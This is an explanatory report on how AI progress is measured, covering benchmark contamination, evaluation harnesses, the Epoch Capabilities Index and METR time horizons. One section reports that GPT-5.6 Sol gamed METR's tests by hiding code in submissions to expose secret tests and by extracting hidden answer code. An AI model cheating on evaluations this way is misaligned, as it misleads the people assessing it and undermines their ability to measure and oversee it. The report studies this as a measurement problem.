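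SWE-bench gives models real bugs from public software projects to fix and checks their fixes with automatic tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which scores rose by 67.3 percentage points in a year. It also reviews evidence that part of the rise came from memorisation. Given only a bug's description, models could name the file containing the bug far more often in the benchmark's projects than in others. Leaked solutions and weak tests that accept faulty fixes may have raised success rates severalfold.

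A lenient test can raise scores without distorting the measured pace of progress. If it gives every model 10 extra points, the gain from one model to the next stays the same. It creates a false jump when newer models are better than older ones at finding the test's weakness, or have seen more of the answers. A test that is too strict rejects working fixes that differ from the expected one, which lowers the highest score a model can reach, as a wrong answer key does.

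FrontierMath allows a check for leaked solutions. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of those held back. Neither difference is statistically significant. With so few problems, this check could miss a small leak, but there is no sign that leaked solutions produced the 38% record on Tier 4.

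### The software around the model

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness sends it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer. It lets a model carry forward notes it writes, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses the developer's own method of compressing long conversations.

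Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Changing how long the model reasoned mattered much less with the adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

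An unsuitable harness can lower a model's score even when the model has the required ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

A comparison between two models is misleading if they were tested with different harnesses. After Astra's release, a widely repeated comparison set its score of 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, but about 37 points of the advertised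 gain came from the change of harness.

Custom harnesses can change scores even more when people already know the games. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-made harness, while every model was scoring below 1% on the official test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that reached 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. The official record on the semi-private games that month was 30.2%.

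Both kinds of harness are defensible. ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same conditions and thinks a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness. But customers can use the developer's memory features, so a test without them may understate what customers can get from the model. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, told The Decoder that different settings for different providers were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." Judging the pace of progress requires a harness that stays the same from one model to the next and leaves room for improvement. Between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score with the adapter rose only from 99.9% to 100%, while the Standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%.

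## Combining benchmarks into one index: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark that lasts a year or two can't show whether progress sped up over four years. Examiners face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty at the same time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues applied a simple version of this method to language models. Epoch AI publishes regularly updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, funded the paper and supplied two of its authors, but Epoch AI owns the index and has made the code public.

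### Ability, difficulty and slope

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve again, with a slope that determines how quickly scores change on either side of 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

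Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same gain takes about 13 points. The best models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, so that gain would take them under a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

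The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so if the best scores rise steadily over time, that pattern doesn't come from fitting the scores to dates.

### How overlapping tests fix the scale

Suppose three models have taken two tests between them:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no score |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no score | 73% |

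Models A and C have no test in common, but Model B took both tests. If we set the difficulty of Test 1 to 0 and assume for now that both slopes are 1, Model A's score of 50% on Test 1 gives it an ability of 0. Model B's 88% on the same test corresponds to log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. On Test 2, B's 27% corresponds to log-odds of −1, so the test's difficulty must be one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C's 73% on Test 2 then puts its ability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. Without B's scores, Test 2 could have any difficulty, and C might be weaker than A.

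One connecting model isn't enough to find the slope. If Test 2 had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and C's ability only 3. A fourth model that took both tests could show which slope is right. If Model D scored 73% on Test 1, it should score 12% on Test 2 with a slope of 1, or 5% with a slope of 2. Random variation can easily hide a difference that small, so a reliable estimate of the slope takes many shared models.

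Real scores never fit the equation exactly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to 1,324 real ones, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The equation explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

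### The two anchors

Benchmark scores show only how models and tests compare with each other. In the example, the predictions would stay the same if we added 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues placed zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and set the unit by fixing that test's slope at 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

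For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability) / (GPT-5's ability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability)

With the paper's numbers, GPT-4 would get 130 + 20 × (−0.21 / 0.84), or 125. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no confidence intervals because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If Model A were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Model C were GPT-5, Model B would score 140 with a slope of 1 on Test 2 and 143 with a slope of 2. All the uncertainty about the slope would appear in B's score because the other two scores can't change.

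### Record scores since GPT-4

The table lists each model that set a record in the edition that Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
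| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
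| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide and includes 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. The best models may therefore have improved by nine points over that period or hardly at all. Any claim that progress sped up in 2024 uses this poorly measured period as its baseline.

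Intervals tend to be narrower for models between the anchors than for those outside them. The interval for o1 spans less than three points, while the one for Claude Fable 5 spans more than six. Weak early models are the hardest to place. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from April 2023, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. Intervals can also be lopsided. Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, but its interval reaches 157.8, which is above GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

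### Why old scores change

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a new score for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, through that, the ECI of every other model that took it. A new estimate for either anchor model shifts the ECI of every non-anchor model, because the anchors are fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Suppose the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 4 and a newer model at 5, which gives the newer model an ECI of 155. If later data raise GPT-5 to 4.4 and leave the other two estimates unchanged, GPT-5 still scores 150, but the newer model drops to 152.7.

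Three editions show how large the changes are in practice. The oldest, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, includes models released up to December 2025. The newest scores come from two of Epoch AI's model pages, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Opus 4.5*, as they stood in late November 2026.

| Model | Oldest edition | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 153 |
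| GPT-5.2 | | 153.3 | 155 |
| GPT-5 Pro | | 150.3 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 150.0 | 152 |

Between the first two editions, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8, as it should with more data. By November, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each gained about two points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, though neither model had changed. A change in Epoch AI's statistical method may explain part of this. The September analysis repeatedly refit the model on resampled data, while the current method is Bayesian. Small leads are especially likely to change. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 is less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and their intervals overlap almost completely, so another revision could reverse their order.

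Combining scores from different editions of the index can therefore show progress that didn't happen. The best model in November scored 173, 10.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score in September. Comparing each record with an older model in the same edition reduces this problem. Claude Fable 5 was 9.2 points above GPT-5.2 in September, and the November record was 18 points above GPT-5.2, a rise of about 8.8 points. With Gemini 3 Pro as the reference, the rise is about 10.6 points. The record clearly went up, but we need a complete table from a single edition to know by how much.

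### Missing scores

A full grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores, and about four-fifths of them were missing from the paper's data. This would matter less if they were missing at random, but developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a model scores ten percentage points above expectation on half its tests and ten below on the other half, and its developer publishes only the higher scores. Near the middle of the curve, ten percentage points are worth about two ECI points on ARC-AGI and five on WeirdML, so the model's ECI could be several points too high.

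To limit this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. These steps can't correct for developers who tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end are of little use for measuring ability. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model would need another 11 ECI points to go from 99% to 99.9%. This rule may become a problem for the strongest models. The November page for GPT-5.2 lists the best score by any model on six named benchmarks, and four are above 90%: FrontierMath Tier 4 at 100%, GPQA Diamond at 97%, a set of mystery-game puzzles at 95% and SimpleQA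 Verified at 94%. The ECI has no maximum, but it can distinguish between the best models only as long as researchers keep producing harder tests.

Difficulty estimates for new tests are also unreliable at first. Ho and colleagues think they are probably too high, because few models have done well on the newest tests. The first model to do well on one could therefore get an ECI that is too high until other models catch up and the estimate improves.

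### Which benchmarks, and how much each one counts

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena that rate models by comparing them with each other. Mathematics and programming suit this format because a computer can check many of the answers. Writing and design are harder to include because people usually judge them by preference.

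Benchmarks count unequally in the index, although nobody sets their weights by hand. Near an ECI of 145, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. If both tests are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result gets almost seven times as much weight, because weight depends on the square of this rate of increase. Tests that separate models sharply have the most influence, whether or not they measure the most important skills.

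The mix of tests affects the rankings because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Adding more programming tests would therefore raise Claude models relative to Gemini models. The mix can also affect trends over time. Reasoning models are particularly good at mathematics and programming, so the index may rise faster if Epoch AI adds many hard tests in those fields.

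Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. But these scores are scaled to match the general index, so they can't show whether AI as a whole has advanced further in mathematics than in other fields.

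*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales. By mid-2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence, a difference that a single number could not show. The human comparisons are somewhat unstable because four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups slightly differently, which moves the projected dates for models to overtake them by months or years.

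### Before GPT-4

The standard index starts in 2023, so it can't show how progress since GPT-4 compares with progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its record series also starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of most models of its time. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released three weeks before GPT-4, has an ECI of about 110, and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 113. If the best model before GPT-4 was near that level, the standard chart leaves out a jump of more than ten points in early 2023, which came before a slow year and then faster growth. Two earlier Epoch AI analyses extended the index further back, but the data for those years are sparse.

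### Does capability have a natural unit?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. For instance, when the index launched, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis. To say that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that existing measures track something related to capability but may stretch or squeeze it in unknown ways.

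The ECI equation illustrates the problem. Define a model's "strength" as 2^((ECI − 130)/5), so that it doubles every five points, and convert the benchmarks' difficulties in the same way. The equation becomes

score / (1 − score) = (strength / difficulty)^(7.2 × slope)

It is just as simple as before and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But the two scales suggest very different histories:

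| Model | ECI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 90 |

In ECI points, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost twice as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. In units of strength, however, the later improvement was almost five times as large as the earlier one. The comparisons differ because a steady rise in ECI points is exponential growth in strength. No benchmark result could show which scale is right.

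The size of a point also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a test. On the logistic curve, the two steps between them are almost equal. If analysts used the cumulative normal curve instead, which is also S-shaped, the second step would be three-quarters as large as the first. The two curves differ by only a few percent for scores between 20% and 80%, so the choice of curve matters mostly for models that score near the bottom or top of a test's range.

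A harder problem is that the ECI uses the same basic curve shape for every benchmark. If the part of the scale below 130 were stretched until the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, most of the apparent change of pace in 2024 would disappear. Benchmarks informative only below 130 would fit just as well with shallower slopes, and those informative only above it wouldn't be affected. The stretch would conflict with the equation only on benchmarks that cover both ranges, where it would put a kink in the curve. The relative size of old and new ECI points therefore depends on this limited set of benchmarks and on the assumption that their curves have no kink.

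The index's straight-line trend could also come partly from how benchmarks are designed and fitted. The fit doesn't use dates, but people design new benchmarks with current models in mind. If each new test covers about 13 ECI points and the best models reach the top of one test a year, the index rises by about 13 points a year. If AI then improves faster and designers respond with tests that cover a wider range of ability, the fit should give those tests shallower slopes. But new tests have few useful scores, and Epoch AI's method pulls uncertain slopes toward the typical value, so the index could keep rising at roughly the same rate and miss some of the acceleration.

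Single benchmarks have the same problem with units as the ECI and use much less data. Ho and colleagues tested how well different measures could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The combined ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath did better than the combined score, at 97%, but only about ten models had both results. So a broad index seems to be a better guide to which models are more capable. But because the test used the logarithm of the horizon, it can't show whether capability grows steadily or exponentially.

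Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In the September table, the whole interval for Claude Fable 5 is above GPT-5's score, which is good evidence that the best models kept improving on these tests after August 2025. Whether they improved faster than before is much less certain, because that depends on whether a point represents the same amount of progress in different parts of the scale.

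*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar distinction with FrontierMath. A model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. The paper recommends tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs, or using data on adoption, investment and economic effects. Such data arrive later and are harder to collect, but they are usually more meaningful. Another option is a single number in a familiar unit, such as the time a task takes a skilled person.

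## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizon

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Doubling times make sense for horizons, unlike for the ECI, but each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress.

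### Timing people, then testing models

In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes after one, two and four hours would give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead.

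METR then runs the model on each task six times, inside a program that gives it tools. A scorer automatically passes or fails every attempt, and people review the ones flagged as possible cheating. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, METR assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero. The 80% horizon is where it equals ln 4, or 1.39, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

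Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over those doublings, so β is about 0.41, and the odds of success drop by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts that the model will complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

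These horizons are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Joining 1,000 one-hour problems wouldn't create a 1,000-hour task, because METR wants work that can't easily be split up.

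### The series since GPT-4

METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit on 3 March 2026. The first five values below come from the January table in METR (2026), before the correction. The last two postdate it, one from Lee and the other from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
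| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | After |

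A single model can have several published horizons. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, and Lee's list from April 2026 puts it at about three hours. The testing platform also affects the horizon. When METR ran its old tasks on a different platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR thinks random variation and the choice of tasks explain more of the January changes than the platform does.

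Errors of this size hardly affect the long-run trend. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is about eight doublings in three years, or one every 135 days. If GPT-4's value is held fixed, the doubling time would be 152 days at the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval and 111 days at the upper end.

### Doubling times by start date

On the revised suite, the average rate of progress since 2019 is almost unchanged, but recent progress looks faster. METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the new suite's figure for the whole period uses those models' old values.

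| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

If horizons had grown at one constant rate, every start date would give the same doubling time, apart from noise. The falling doubling times are therefore some evidence that growth sped up, but they don't show when, or whether the pace was still increasing at the end of 2025. The periods also overlap, because all three lines include the models released since 2024. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the line since 2023 on the new suite but none for the line since 2024, which has fewer models. Only 11 models on the new suite set a record when they came out.

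People can therefore choose a start date that suits their argument, and doubling times of seven months and three months may both be correct readings of METR's data. The data support the claims that the best models' horizons doubled every six to seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, and that the models released since 2024 lie on a line about twice as steep. They don't establish 89 days as the single rate of AI progress or January 2024 as a turning point.

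The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time almost as much as the start date does. On the old suite, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 188 days between their releases. On the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 148 days. METR says that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

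Even on one suite, the estimated doubling time depends on the models available at the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. By January, METR's fit to models since 2024 on the old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days. The later fit included more models, and the methods may also have differed.

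### An easy stretch in the middle

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting the results of 26 models with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version.

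This probably explains part of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, and o1, released that December, had a horizon of 40 minutes on Lee's list. The horizon therefore doubled three times in seven months, mostly across the flat stretch, where a modest gain in ability produces a large gain in minutes.

The flat stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, because the best models had already passed it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, horizons rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. The intervals for both models are wide, but this is still much faster than the average since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but they object to treating equal multiples of task length as equal steps in difficulty.

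### Too few long tasks

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. By 2026 it was running out of tasks the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, a month after the revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

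With so few long tasks, small changes in results can change a horizon a lot. At the slope in the Opus 4.5 example, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length has twice the horizon of one that succeeds on 50%. With only five tasks in the longest range, one more success raises the pass rate there by 20 percentage points. The rest of the suite makes the fit less sensitive to such changes, but when a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, those results give little information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

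Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5.2's value is right, that range is consistent with anything from no progress to a doubling about every 18 days. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact.

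The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, while the times for shorter tasks are right, the rise from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 hours with Mythos Preview would be three doublings instead of four, and the doubling time over that period would be a third longer. An error that doubled every task's time would double every horizon and leave the pace unchanged.

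### How to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

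| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the standard rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. On a chart, that result would look like a pause since February. If the cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is nearly seven working weeks and the chart rises steeply. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at the 89-day doubling time and two and a half years at the 196-day one.

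None of the three rules gives a good measure of ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures robust.

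The standard rule could also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't if newer models cheat more than older ones, because it would lower their horizons by more. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might score differently with a stricter warning against cheating.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be sensible for assessing the risk from one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

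### The November 2026 suite

On 20 November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

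The earlier trend lines give a rough check on this, because METR fitted them before any 2026 models came out. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, just over nine months before Astra's release. From there, the horizon would have reached about 14 hours by September 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, about 24 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and about 48 hours if it doubled every 89 days. A 40-hour working week is closest to the last of these. So horizons seem to have kept growing at roughly the fast recent rate, and there is no sign of a plateau.

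It is harder to say whether they sped up further. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89 days in January's table, but the tasks and models have changed and the newer figure was reported without an interval. The 3.6-month figure also matches the pace that *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the January data, about 10x a year compared with about 3x before 2024. That analysis projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figure does not clearly show a slowdown, but an average over many months could hide a recent change.

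Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a similar horizon from an indirect estimate by Todd, who used scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the old relationship between index scores and horizons still holds for models well beyond the older suite's reliable range.

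The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but it is still hard to determine how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. Timing people on week-long work is slow and expensive, and timing a month-long task would require several people to work for a month each.

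METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that needs no pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% improvement in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The trial's results separate newer models from older ones, but the estimate of human spending is very uncertain, and one trial on one contest is too little to establish a trend.

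### Unrealistic tasks and a small human sample

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One reason he gives is that the tasks are contrived, and he cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or judgement. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have penalties for mistakes.

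METR accepts most of this. Its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also says an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by someone who knows the project. Naam reports much shorter horizons, of minutes at an 80% success rate, on research work inside OpenAI and Google.

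To judge the pace of progress, we most need to know whether horizons on messy work grow as fast as horizons on clean work. If messiness always cuts a horizon to a tenth, the doubling time is the same for both. But developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR's older suites consist of such tasks. Progress on them could therefore be faster than on other work.

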